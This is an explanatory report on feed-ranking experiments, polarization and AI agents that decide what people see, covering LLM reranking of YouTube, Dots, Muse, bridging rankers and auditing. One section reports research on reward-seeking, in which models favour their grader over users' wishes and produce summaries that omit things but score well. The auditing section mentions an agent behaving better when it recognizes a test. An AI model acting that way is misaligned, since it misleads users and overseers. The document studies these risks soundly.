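Switching on X's algorithm changed people's opinions on current issues but not their feelings about the parties. The 2018 deactivation study also found a clearer effect on opinions about issues than on feelings.

In other experiments, feelings changed more than opinions, so opinions do not always move first. Levy's participants became slightly less hostile without changing their political opinions, and leaving Facebook in 2020 had a larger estimated effect on feelings than on issue polarization. Whether feelings or opinions change may depend more on the content, which was news from opposing outlets in Levy's experiment and more posts by political activists in the one on X.

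Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in what researchers measured. Gauthier and colleagues measured whether opinions had moved to the left or right. The Meta studies' measure of issue polarization captures how closely people's opinions match their party's. If supporters of both parties moved equally far to the right, the distance between them would stay the same, so an experiment that measured only polarization would not detect the shift.

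This may have happened in the 2020 deactivation experiment. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and seemed to reduce it among strong Republicans, though the reduction was not significant. Allcott and colleagues point out that both changes would follow if leaving Facebook had moved people in both parties towards Democratic positions. That would match the direction of the result on X. But this evidence comes from subgroups, and the estimated shift in issue positions across the whole sample was not significant. Even so, the possibility makes a null result on issue polarization weaker evidence that feeds don't change opinions.

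### Beyond American elections

All the experiments in the table studied Americans, and most took place around a national election. The advertising researchers say effects could be larger earlier in a campaign, or in places where voters are less divided and the media cover the election less heavily.

A few experiments in other countries measured polarization, but they tested the effect of leaving Facebook rather than of changing its ranking. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*) recruited 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election and offered a random half €80 to deactivate Facebook until after the second round of voting. People who left knew less about political news, as in the United States. Polarization did not change, whether measured by feelings about parties, the left and right, or people with and without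 an immigrant background.

The smallest effect this study had a good chance of detecting was 0.14 standard deviations, more than four times the American estimate. It can rule out a dramatic effect in France but cannot show whether the effect there was similar to the American one. Some participants may also have kept using Facebook. The polling company checked that accounts were inactive, yet only a little over a third of the people assigned to leave said they had not looked at their feed.

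A smaller experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, by Asimovic and colleagues, found an effect in the opposite direction. In July 2019, 556 people began a study that tested the effects of leaving Facebook during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left became more hostile to other ethnic groups. The researchers suggested that people who stayed may have seen expressions of regret from those groups, while people who left talked about the war mainly with their own. If they are right, the effect of a feed depends on who people would otherwise talk to.

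Arceneaux and colleagues combined the deactivation studies and found an average effect on polarization of about zero. This average mixes party hostility in two rich democracies with ethnic hostility in a country that had fought a civil war, so it does not show that Facebook has no effect anywhere. Facebook could make people more hostile in one place and less hostile in another, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

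The comparison with the national trend does not transfer to other countries either. Boxell and colleagues found that polarization rose in five of the other eleven countries and fell in six. In Germany it fell by 0.37 points a year, so a ranker that reduced it by 1.5 degrees there would add the equivalent of about four years of decline. Countries with many parties also need a different measure, since a voter can dislike one rival party and like another.

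The table also covers only Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X. Short-video platforms such as TikTok rely less on friends and followed accounts, so their rankers control more of what people see. The effects there could be larger, and the experiments on older platforms are of little use for estimating them.

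## What the experiments imply for AI agents that decide what people see

None of the feed experiments tested an AI agent that was free to choose its own criterion for what to show. Some of the reranking experiments used language models, but the researchers told the models what to look for and wrote the rules that turned the models' outputs into a feed. Companies now offer agents that read a user's email, messages and websites and decide what is worth mentioning. The feed experiments are only indirect evidence about these agents, and that evidence is stronger the more an agent's job resembles ranking a feed.

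### Four jobs with different amounts of discretion

A language model can do any of four jobs that affect what people see. The jobs differ in how much discretion the model has, meaning the power to decide case by case what a person sees instead of following a fixed formula.

| Job | Who sets the criterion | What the model judges | What else the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring posts under a fixed rule | A designer, in a formula | Whether a post has a certain property, or how likely the user is to act on it | The other posts, further down |
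| Ranking by an instruction in words | A designer or the user | What the words mean for each post, and how to trade one aim against another | The other posts, further down |
| Reading for a user and reporting back | The user, often only in general terms | What matters, what to leave out and how to word the rest | The originals, if the user opens them |
| Labelling or removing posts | The platform, in a policy | Whether a post breaks the policy | Nothing of a removed post |

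A model that only scores posts has the least discretion. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-3.5 only classified posts, and a formula then used those classifications to rank the feed.

An instruction in words leaves more to the model's judgment. If a user asks for "less outrage and more local news", the model has to decide what to do with a furious post about the closure of a local school. Two models may reasonably treat the post differently, and the user and the designer may never learn that the model made a choice.

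A personal agent has the most discretion, because a request such as "tell me what I missed" includes almost no criteria for choosing what to show. The agent also rewrites what it selects, so the user doesn't see the original order or wording.

An AI system that labels or removes posts can have a lot of power even if it has little discretion. For example, a model that checks posts for links to known scam sites can hide a post from millions of people. A personal agent has much more discretion but affects one user at a time. A moderator with the instruction "remove harmful posts" would have a lot of discretion and also affect many people.

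### What companies run in late 2026

X uses Grok, the chatbot family from its sister company, in two ways. The first is in the ranker, a transformer that X adapted from the published code of Grok-1, an early version of the chatbot. The transformer only supplies the predictions for X's weighted sum, about sixty for each post according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* calls it a "Grok-like large language model", but it isn't a chatbot that reads each post and decides whether it deserves attention. It scores each post without comparing it with the other candidates, so it can't judge whether the feed as a whole is balanced. A later step spreads out posts that are too similar.

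The second use is labelling. A system called Grox classifies posts by category and checks them for spam and breaches of X's policies. Separate visibility rules then allow a post, cover it with a warning that the user can tap through, or drop it. These rules skip 26 checks for posts from accounts the user follows, so X can hide a post from strangers and still show it to the author's followers.

Labels may also change the ranking. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. Mick concludes from X's description in the code that the ranker ignores predicted replies if a post is labelled as pushing people to reply. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the change is live. If it is, one judgement by a language model can outweigh the rest of the formula. In the earlier example, the invented tax complaint scored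 0.18 with a reply weight of 5, and 0.15 of that score came from predicted replies. With the label it would score 0.03, below the holiday photograph's 0.15.

X published the code for its visibility rules in August 2026 and began testing a tool that shows people the labels on their own posts, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). An anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing*, lists Grox's prompts among the things X left out. Outsiders can therefore read what a label does to a post, but not the instructions for applying it. SpaceXAI does publish the prompts for its chatbot, Grok.

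Users can describe the feed they want in words, at least in research systems. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites two such systems. Bonsai builds social media feeds around what users say they want, and CTRL-Rec lets people control a recommender in ordinary language.

Personal agents have reached the market faster. OpenAI launched Dots for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Its advertised tasks include scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. It can also review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the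 UK and EU today* thought the best thing about Dots was what it does unasked, and said it had spotted something the reviewer had missed.

*OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's help pages, that this unprompted research is read-only. That limit is a sensible protection against unwanted emails and purchases, but it doesn't control what the agent leaves out, because the agent needs no permission to omit something.

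Meta launched its own agent, Muse, the same month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, Muse can book, buy and negotiate, and Meta has promised to keep conversations with it away from advertising. That promise is about what Meta does with the conversations, not how Muse chooses what to mention.

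Muse has since moved closer to the feed. *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 2026) reports that Instagram now prompts people to let Muse sort their saved posts. It also appears in some users' Instagram messages and offers to catch them up on memes, according to TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs*. An agent that can summarize the memes a user missed can presumably summarize the news in the same way, though saved posts and memes are harmless things to select and most of what either company advertises is errands.

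### How language models rank political videos

In a study published in June 2026, Ghasemian and colleagues directly tested what happens when a language model reorders YouTube's recommendations to suit a viewer's history, and whether an extra instruction changes the result.

The researchers started with the viewing records of 128 American adults from 2021 and 2022. In earlier work, automated accounts had watched the same videos in the same order and recorded the top 30 recommendations beside each one. The researchers split these records into sessions of ten watched videos and kept 9,848 sessions, from 97 people, in which at least half the videos were about politics or society. They then gave a language model summaries of the ten watched videos and the 30 recommended videos, and the model ranked the recommended ones.

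The researchers tested two prompts on GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), GPT-5.6 Sol (a much more capable one from 2026) and Qwen3.8 (a large open model). In the first, they asked the model only to match recommendations well to the viewer's recent history. In the second, they asked it to keep recommendations relevant while broadening the range of topics and political views and ranking conspiratorial or extreme political content lower.

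The main measure is the probability that a video of a certain kind ranks above a randomly chosen video of any other kind. A value of 0.5 means the ranking separates the two no better than chance. The table gives this probability for conspiratorial or extreme videos in sessions where the viewer had been watching right-leaning content. It was 0.48 in YouTube's own order.

| Model | Asked only to personalize | Also asked to diversify and demote |
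|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Two of the three models moved this material up in response to the plain request, which hadn't asked for it. It made up about 35% of their top five recommendations (counting higher positions more heavily), compared with 20% of YouTube's. All three models also favoured videos that shared the viewer's politics. They ranked such a video above another 59% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for YouTube.

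With the longer prompt, all three models ranked conspiratorial and extreme videos lower than YouTube had. The rankings lost most of the relevance gained with the plain request, but they still matched the viewer's interests at least as well as YouTube's did. Under the plain request, the models had narrowed the political range of the top recommendations. The instruction to "diversify" mostly undid this, but did not make the range detectably wider than YouTube's.

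The narrowing also happens without language models. A simpler method, which ranks videos by how closely their text resembles what the viewer has watched, favoured agreeable and extreme videos about as strongly as the language models did. Any software that closely matches the political videos someone has watched will tend to match their politics too, because people on each side use different language.

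To separate topic from politics, Ghasemian and colleagues built artificial sessions in which a viewer had watched only, say, right-wing videos about immigration. The models then ranked left-wing videos about immigration against right-wing videos about other topics. On abortion and immigration, the models favoured videos on the same topic, even though these came from the other side. On elections, they tended to favour videos that matched the viewer's politics, probably because election videos overlap with so many other subjects. When every candidate was about the same topic, all the models favoured the viewer's side, whether left or right, so they showed no fixed preference for either in this test.

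No viewer saw any of these rankings, so the study is evidence only about exposure. It covers too few left-leaning viewers to show much about them. The label "conspiratorial or extreme" is also rough. Two human annotators agreed only moderately on it, and the final human verdict matched the labelling model on 62% of the videos the model flagged. Labelling errors could explain the main contrast only if they favoured one prompt over the other, which seems unlikely because the longer prompt produced the contrast in all three models.

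Models may also favour particular sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested twelve language models by giving them information attributed to different outlets. Several models consistently preferred some sources to others, and these preferences could outweigh the content itself. The preferences persisted when the prompt told the models to avoid them, which makes instructions look less dependable than they did in the YouTube study. Instructions may work better on a property the model can recognize in a text, such as conspiratorial framing, than on a bias in its own choices.

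An agent that summarizes news can also mislead people through simple errors, even if it has no political leaning. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*). The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and serious problems with sources in 31%. Those assistants are more than a year old, and current ones are probably better.

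### Exposure is easy to change

The feed experiments' finding about exposure is the safest to apply to AI agents. Researchers changed what people saw by large percentages with every method they tried, and Ghasemian and colleagues did it with a few lines of text. A personal agent should have at least as much influence over what the user sees, because it shows them much less. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, the average participant with a standard Facebook feed saw about 250 posts a day. If an assistant replaces those posts with one summary, the user has far less chance to notice that something is missing.

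Suppose that 5 of the 250 posts concern a planned change to local schools, and that the summary mentions ten posts. An assistant that picked posts at random would leave the subject out on about 81% of days, so the user couldn't infer suppression from one missing mention. If the subject came up at the same rate every day, it would take about two weeks for the chance that this assistant had never mentioned it to fall to around 5%. Until then, an assistant that suppressed the subject completely would be hard to distinguish from one that picked at random. Someone scrolling through the feed would have five chances to see the subject on the first day.

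The difference between an AI agent and a ranker is one of degree, because users also don't see most of the posts that a ranker rejects or moves far down.

One advantage of an agent over a feed is that the user can question it. A user can ask whether there was any news about schools, or ask for the ten items the agent nearly included. But people have to suspect an omission before they ask about it. Many users will also keep looking at their ordinary feeds, so the agent will add to what they see. It may even widen the range, since it can read far more than a person has time for.

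### The objective matters more than whether an algorithm is used

Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings in opposite directions by moving hostile posts up for some and down for others. The YouTube study shows that language models' effect on exposure also depends on what they are set to look for. The question "should an AI choose what people see?" is therefore too general to answer, because the same model could power an agent that looks for calm explanations of both sides or one that looks for whatever will hold the user's attention.

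Writing a good objective may not be enough. In the reranking experiments, a designer chose a formula that worked the same way every time. A language model interprets its instruction separately for each user, and the three models in the YouTube study responded differently to the same text. An instruction such as "be balanced" can mean equal numbers of posts from each side, coverage in proportion to the evidence, or something else.

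A personal agent that faithfully follows an objective written by its user might leave out posts from the other political side. When Milli and colleagues simulated a Twitter feed from people's stated preferences, the feed contained less anger mainly because it left them out. Whether such an agent would make people more hostile is uncertain, since removing or adding posts that people agreed with had little effect on attitudes in most of the experiments.

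The objective that worked on X may also matter less for an agent that writes summaries. The posts were hostile mostly in their tone and their contempt for the other party. If an agent reports that a senator "criticized the tax bill", the user never sees the contempt. This could reduce partisan anger more than any ranking does, or it could hide from people how their own side talks. The feed experiments tested neither possibility.

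### Effects can outlast the ranker

On X, people who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. An agent could have a similar lasting influence if it subscribes a user to newsletters, suggests accounts to follow or keeps a record of what the user seems to like. Dots and Muse can already act for their users, so they might make some of these choices without a click from the user.

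A new agent that learns a person's tastes from their viewing history can learn partly from choices that an old ranker prompted, even after the person has stopped using that ranker. The plain prompt in the YouTube study made two models promote conspiratorial videos to people who had watched such videos before. YouTube's recommendations may have led those people to some of the videos they had watched.

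There are also reasons to expect agents' effects to persist less than those of feeds. Someone who reads a summary may never notice which account a fact came from, and so never follow that account. A company can also let users erase an agent's record of them in one step, while someone who has followed dozens of accounts must unfollow each one. The evidence of persistence from X is also indirect, although Nature Asia (2026) presents it as showing that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed".

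### Harm can be invisible in average attitudes

Null results for the average user can hide serious effects on a few people. This is more worrying with agents because a single omission can matter, whereas a ranker usually affects a user through hundreds of small changes in the order of posts. If an assistant fails to mention a voter registration deadline, the person may be unable to vote, regardless of how they feel about the parties.

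Suppose this kept one user in 200 from voting, in a population where 70% would otherwise vote. Turnout would fall by half a percentage point, or about 0.011 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 130,000 people in each group for a good chance of detecting that fall, according to the formula for the minimum detectable effect. They could find the problem far more easily by giving the agent a set of messages that includes a deadline and checking the summary. Agents are easier to test this way than feeds because the harm can show up in the output before anyone reads it.

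The harm might also reach people who don't use an agent, through what others post. Writers already study X's ranker closely. Mick, for example, uses an AI model to go through each release of the code and turns the changes into advice. If enough readers relied on agents, writers would have an incentive to write for the agents. An experiment that gave agents to a few thousand people would miss this effect for the same reason the feed experiments missed changes in what people post.

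But writers on social media can see their likes and replies rise or fall. A personal agent reads in private and gives writers no such signal, which should slow any adaptation to agents. Agents could also make provocation less rewarding if their users never see, and so never reply to, posts meant to provoke them. The direction of the effect is as uncertain for agents as for rankers, and there is less evidence.

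### Selecting is different from persuading

In all the feed experiments, the software chose among posts that other people had written. A chatbot can also compose an argument for a particular person and answer objections, and research on this has found much larger effects.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants stated their opinion on an issue before and after discussing it with a model that was trying to change their mind. A conversation moved opinions more than a short written message by the same model did. The version most optimized for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In follow-ups a month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

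Those 16 points and the 2 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment measure different things, so they don't show that talking is eight times as powerful as ranking. The first figure is for an opinion on a single issue, immediately after a conversation about it, and the second is for feelings towards a party, a day after a week of altered feeds. Participants in the persuasion experiments had also agreed to spend several minutes on the subject, while people scroll past most posts in a second or two. Still, the difference is large enough that evidence from feeds can't set an upper limit on what a conversational agent could do.

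Training the models specifically to persuade raised their persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and prompting raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the person and using a larger model mattered less. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with claims presented as facts and evidence, though the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

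If people are persuaded mostly by facts, then choosing which facts to mention is a large part of persuasion. A personal agent that reports back to its user selects from what others have written, as a ranker does, but like an advocate it presents the result in its own words. Its user has also asked for the report and is paying attention. The agent could therefore have a larger effect per item than a feed does, even if it isn't trying to persuade anyone. This is an inference from two separate bodies of research. To test it, researchers could give people summaries that differ only in which true facts they include, and measure opinions before and after.

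### When the learned aim differs from the stated one

Software that learns from data learns to do well on whatever its training measures, which may only partly match what its designer intended. The assumption so far, that a ranker or an agent pursues the objective its designer wrote down, may therefore be wrong.

X says its ranker is meant to find content that is relevant to the user, but it trains the ranker to predict actions, including angry replies. The ranker can therefore work as built and still mistake "outrage for interest", as Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) puts it.

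Such gaps were easier to find when engineers wrote ranking rules by hand. Wiedemann, in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, points out that earlier versions of the code revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. X says it has since removed every hand-written feature and most of the rules of thumb, leaving the transformer to learn relevance from what users do. If the model had learned to favour someone, reading the code would not reveal it.

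Companies train language models that act as agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (often another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. What the grader rewards is usually also what the user wants, and in those cases a model that aims for either one gets the same score. Training could therefore produce a model with either aim.

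In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell whether a model is trying to score well or to do what people want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. More reinforcement learning had apparently made the model give less weight to what people wanted and more to what would score well.

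The same thing could affect a personal agent, although the experiment did not involve choosing news and used one training run of one model, without the safety training that companies give to products. A grader that reads the agent's summaries but not the 250 posts behind them might give 7 out of 10 to a slightly crowded summary that covers nine of the ten things that matter to the user, and 8 to one that covers six but reads beautifully. Training on these scores would favour the second kind of summary, even if the company told the agent to include everything important. Users who rate the summaries would make the same mistake, because they haven't read the posts either.

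A grader with access to the posts could penalize omissions, so the problem is avoidable in principle, though more easily for some subjects than for others. People can agree that a summary should have mentioned a cancelled flight, but they are much less likely to agree on which of the day's political stories it should have mentioned. The grader's scores will favor some of those stories anyway, if only because of how it was trained.

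A model's training can also protect users. In the YouTube study, Ghasemian and colleagues tried a third prompt that told the models to favour partisan content. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 such requests. It was also the only model that did not significantly promote conspiratorial videos when the prompt asked only for personalization. The prompts did not tell it to behave differently from the other two models. The researchers suggest that a similar restraint may explain both results, but they could not observe the cause.

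## Who sets the objective and how outsiders can check it

Someone has to choose what a ranker or an agent is designed to achieve, and no choice is neutral. Even a chronological feed gives more exposure to people who post more often. The company that runs the system could make the choice, as could each user, or the public through law. A formula meant to favour no side could also replace that choice. Outsiders also need to be able to check whether the system does what its owner says, which is hard when its effects on opinion are as small as those in the field experiments.

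### The platform

At present companies mostly set the objective, and the best argument for leaving the choice to them is that they can see the whole system, test a change on millions of people and reverse it quickly if it goes wrong. Meta's emergency measures in 2020 seem to have reduced the share of untrustworthy news while an election result was in dispute, and no legislature could have acted that fast.

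But Meta also decided when to end those measures. A platform earns money from attention, and its owner may have political interests. About seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much power in politics (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). In the same survey, 55% said the same of news outlets, so part of the objection may be to anyone who selects political information for a large audience.

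### The user

A feed takes up its user's time, so a simple answer is to let each user choose its objective. People who want different things then don't have to agree. They can change a setting, switch to a third-party feed, or tell a personal agent what they want.

In a 2026 poll, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

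A poll counts each person once, but an engagement ranker learns most from the people who use it most. Suppose the heaviest users are a fifth of the total and each spend eight times as long on social media as a lighter user. YouGov's overall figures would then imply that lighter users prefer chronological feeds by about 48% to 22%. Weighting each person's preference by time spent would shrink the chronological lead from 20 points to about 5.

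Neither way of counting is obviously right. Heavy users have the most at stake, but they may like the algorithm because it formed their habits, or because people who dislike it have left. Age may also be involved. In an earlier YouGov poll (*Democrats twice as likely as Republicans to say misinformation on social media*), adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. In March 2023, only 38% of adults under 30 had preferred algorithmic feeds, so these preferences can change within a few years.

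Many people who say they prefer a chronological feed seem never to switch to one. Only 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment on X were using the chronological feed at the start, though this sample is not directly comparable to the sample of people who were asked which feed they prefer.

The poll is a good reason to offer a chronological feed that people can easily find and keep. But a quarter of Americans prefer the alternative, so the poll gives little support for imposing one on everyone. Respondents were also probably not thinking of side effects, such as the extra posts from untrustworthy sources in Facebook's chronological feed in 2020. Better questions might help, and Condom-Tibau and colleagues cite research on structured ways to help people describe the algorithm they want.

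Even when users express their preferences well, their feeds can affect other people. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the Add News ranker had the largest estimated effect on polarization and also the largest estimated negative effect on people's experience. Many users would presumably turn such a ranker off if they could, so a society that wanted to reduce partisan hostility couldn't rely on individual choice.

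A personal agent lets users describe an objective in more detail than a menu allows. But the company that trains the agent still influences how it interprets a word like "important", so the user and the company both help set the objective.

### The law

The main argument for using law is that elections and public hostility affect people who never open the app. A law can also bind competing companies at the same time, so none loses users by acting first. Three in five Americans, including majorities in both parties, want more government rules for how social media companies do business (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies*). Those rules include age checks for children, so this support may not extend to rules on how feeds rank political posts.

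The chief objection is that a government with the power to set a ranker's objective could use it against its opponents. Even rules that do not set the objective can attract this criticism. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data. None of these determines which posts X promotes. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee nevertheless released a document on the fine, billed as a "secret censorship ruling", which revived claims that the EU's digital rules amount to censorship.

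The DSA mostly avoids choosing an objective. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, but lets the companies that run them design the ranker. This limits the danger of political control, but it also means the companies are the first to judge what counts as a serious risk.

### Bridging as an impartial standard

A bridging ranker promotes posts that opposing groups both value. It is appealing because nobody has to decide which side is right. Suppose two parties have the same number of supporters on a platform, and the ranker predicts exactly what share of each party's supporters would approve of a post. The figures below are invented.

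| Post | Party A approves | Party B approves | Average | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at party B | 60% | 2% | 31% | 2% | 1.2% |
| True report of corruption in party B | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Guide to a new tax form | 25% | 22% | 23.5% | 22% | 5.5% |

Ranking by average approval, much as an engagement ranker would, puts the insult first, while ranking by the lower of the two parties' approval figures puts the tax guide first and the insult last. Party A's supporters then can't move a post that party B dislikes up the ranking by approving of it more strongly.

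The corruption report shows the problem with the standard. The report is true and important, but it ranks well below a guide to a tax form because the party it embarrasses doesn't like it. Multiplying the two parties' approval rates, another reasonable way to reward shared approval, gives the two items almost the same score. If 12% of party B approved of the report instead of 10%, it would rank first under this formula. The choice of formula therefore has political consequences, even though both formulas treat the parties identically.

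Someone must also decide which groups' approval affects the ranking. A ranker that promotes posts Democrats and Republicans agree on may give a low rank to the complaint of a small minority that neither party cares about. The groups' members may also never be asked what they think. For Diverse Approval, one of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, a language model predicted what the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable. If the model was wrong about either party, members of that party had no way to correct it.

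The word "bridging" also covers promoting posts for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, regardless of who would approve of them. Two of the other rankers in that experiment did this. A calm, well-argued case for banning abortion could score well on those qualities but get little shared approval.

### Whether reducing hostility is itself political

Most of the experimental rankers were meant to reduce hostility between parties, and critics can object that this is a political goal. A party's actions may justify anger at it. If one party tries to overturn an election, a ranker that makes voters feel warmer towards both parties helps the guilty one more. A calmer feed may also favour the status quo, because movements for change often depend on anger and people who are content with things as they are don't need it.

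A ranker that moves down hostile posts can also move down justified criticism. Piccardi and colleagues' ranker moved down posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters and opposition to cooperating with that party. The score does not depend on whether a post's accusation is true, so an angry post urging people to shun a party that had really attacked democracy could reach the threshold as easily as one making a baseless accusation.

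Stray and colleagues accept that their work raises "serious ethical and political questions". They answer that disagreement is basic to democracy and that they want "to transform conflict from destructive to constructive forms", not enforce consensus. They draw on conflict resolution and on agonistic democratic theory, the view that democracies need real conflict but that opponents should treat each other as legitimate.

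The distinction between constructive and destructive conflict is sensible, but the researchers' main measure can't detect it. People rate the other party more warmly if they respect its voters while still opposing its policies, but also if they have stopped caring about politics. The researchers also measured empathy between the groups and support for political violence, which are closer to the distinction, and neither changed detectably. The small rise in general trust is some evidence for their view. Better evidence would be that people with the new rankers still voted, protested and punished politicians who broke the rules, but with less hostility.

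Researchers also disagree about whether affective polarization harms democracy. Stray and colleagues cite research linking it to political intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms, difficulty in compromising and sometimes violence. They also acknowledge that some scholars find limited evidence linking it to undemocratic norms and violence. One of the papers they cite is Broockman, Kalla and Westwood's "Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not".

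Dislike of the other party might not make people more willing to break democratic rules, even if those who feel it most strongly are also the most willing to break them. In that case, making them feel a little warmer toward the other party would not protect democracy. The null result on support for violence does not settle this, because polarization fell too little to produce a detectable change. Even if half of the fall had carried over, support for violence would have dropped by only about 0.014 standard deviations.

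Even if the sceptics are right, many people don't enjoy hostility, which is a more modest reason to reduce it. In 2023, Twitter users preferred the political posts in their chronological feeds to the ones the ranker chose. But this reason rests on users' preferences, so it gives a platform no grounds to override a user who wants an angry feed.

### Why users can't notice a small shift in opinion

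Whoever sets the objective, others will want to check its effects, but no user could detect from their own feelings an effect as small as those found by Levy and by Stray and colleagues. Those effects on feelings about the parties were about 0.03 standard deviations. If the gap between people's ratings of the two parties has a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an effect of that size changes the gap by 0.75 degrees. Even if people's answers in two surveys correlate at 0.8, each person's gap will typically differ by about 16 degrees between the surveys for unrelated reasons.

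Detecting the change takes a large experiment. The 2.8 in the formula for the minimum detectable effect is the 1.96 standard errors an estimate needs to be significant, plus another 0.84 so that 80% of estimates pass that line. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect an effect of d standard deviations:

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)².

| True effect | People per group | With an earlier survey (correlation 0.8) |
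|---|---|---|
| 0.20 s.d. | about 390 | about 140 |
| 0.10 s.d. | about 1,600 | about 560 |
| 0.03 s.d. | about 17,400 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01 s.d. | about 157,000 | about 56,000 |

To detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, researchers thus need about 35,000 people in total to answer the final survey, or 12,500 if they have a good earlier survey. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the last survey had 22% as many responses as the first. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 56,000 people with the earlier survey and 157,000 without it.

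A small study is almost useless for telling a small effect from no effect. With 100 people in each group and no earlier survey, the chance of a significant result is about 5.5% if the effect is 0.03 standard deviations and 5% if there is no effect. A company could truthfully report that such a study had found no significant effect, whether or not there was one.

### Auditing what a system shows

An exposure audit, which measures what a system shows people, needs far fewer participants than a study of what they come to believe. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new ranker has halved the hostile share of a feed, from 10% to 5%. If the posts were independent, about 430 posts from each version would be enough, which is less than three days of the average participant's feed in Piccardi and colleagues' study. Posts in the same feed tend to resemble each other, so a real audit needs more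 posts from many accounts, but it doesn't need tens of thousands of people.

The difference is even larger for a personal agent that might omit something important. An auditor could give the agent 600 test inboxes, each containing a voter registration deadline. If the agent mentioned the deadline every time, the auditor could be 95% confident that it omits deadlines in fewer than 1 in 200 inboxes of that kind (0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Finding the same fault through its effect on turnout could take about 130,000 people in each group.

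Audits also suit agents because an experiment on attitudes takes weeks or months, and the company may replace the model before the results come out. An auditor can run the same test inboxes through each new version before its release and compare the summaries.

But an audit covers only the failures its designers thought of. Test inboxes also lack the long personal history that a real agent may use, and an agent that can recognize a test may behave better during it. An audit can't establish whether exposure affects anyone. That requires experiments on people, but researchers wouldn't need a new experiment for every version. If a large trial found that a certain kind of post made people more hostile, auditors could check whether each new version showed more of it. This assumes people still react as they did in the trial, so researchers would have to repeat the trial from time to time.

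### How outsiders get access

Condom-Tibau and colleagues identify three obstacles for outside researchers, who can't change a closed platform's ranker, can't see what it showed to whom, and don't know how the company has configured it. Platforms run large experiments all the time but usually don't disclose them.

Browser extensions get around the first two obstacles for volunteers on computers, but they can't show why the platform chose a post. Published code, such as X's, helps with the third obstacle, although reading it doesn't show what a trained model has learned.

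Open platforms such as Bluesky remove more of the obstacles, because outsiders can supply their own feeds. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point to early studies that tested alternative feeds during major political events or changed the app to protect users from emotional manipulation. But most research on open platforms has so far been observational.

These platforms are good places to compare possible objectives, but an experiment on Bluesky can't show whether Instagram's ranker works the way Meta says it does. Outsiders need access to Instagram to check that, and the DSA is the main attempt to give them that access by law.

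### The right to a feed without profiling

Under the DSA, very large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and users must be able to find it easily and choose it at any time. *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes profiling as automated personalization based on patterns in a person's data or behaviour. Coimisiún na Meán supervises Meta because the company has its European base in Ireland.

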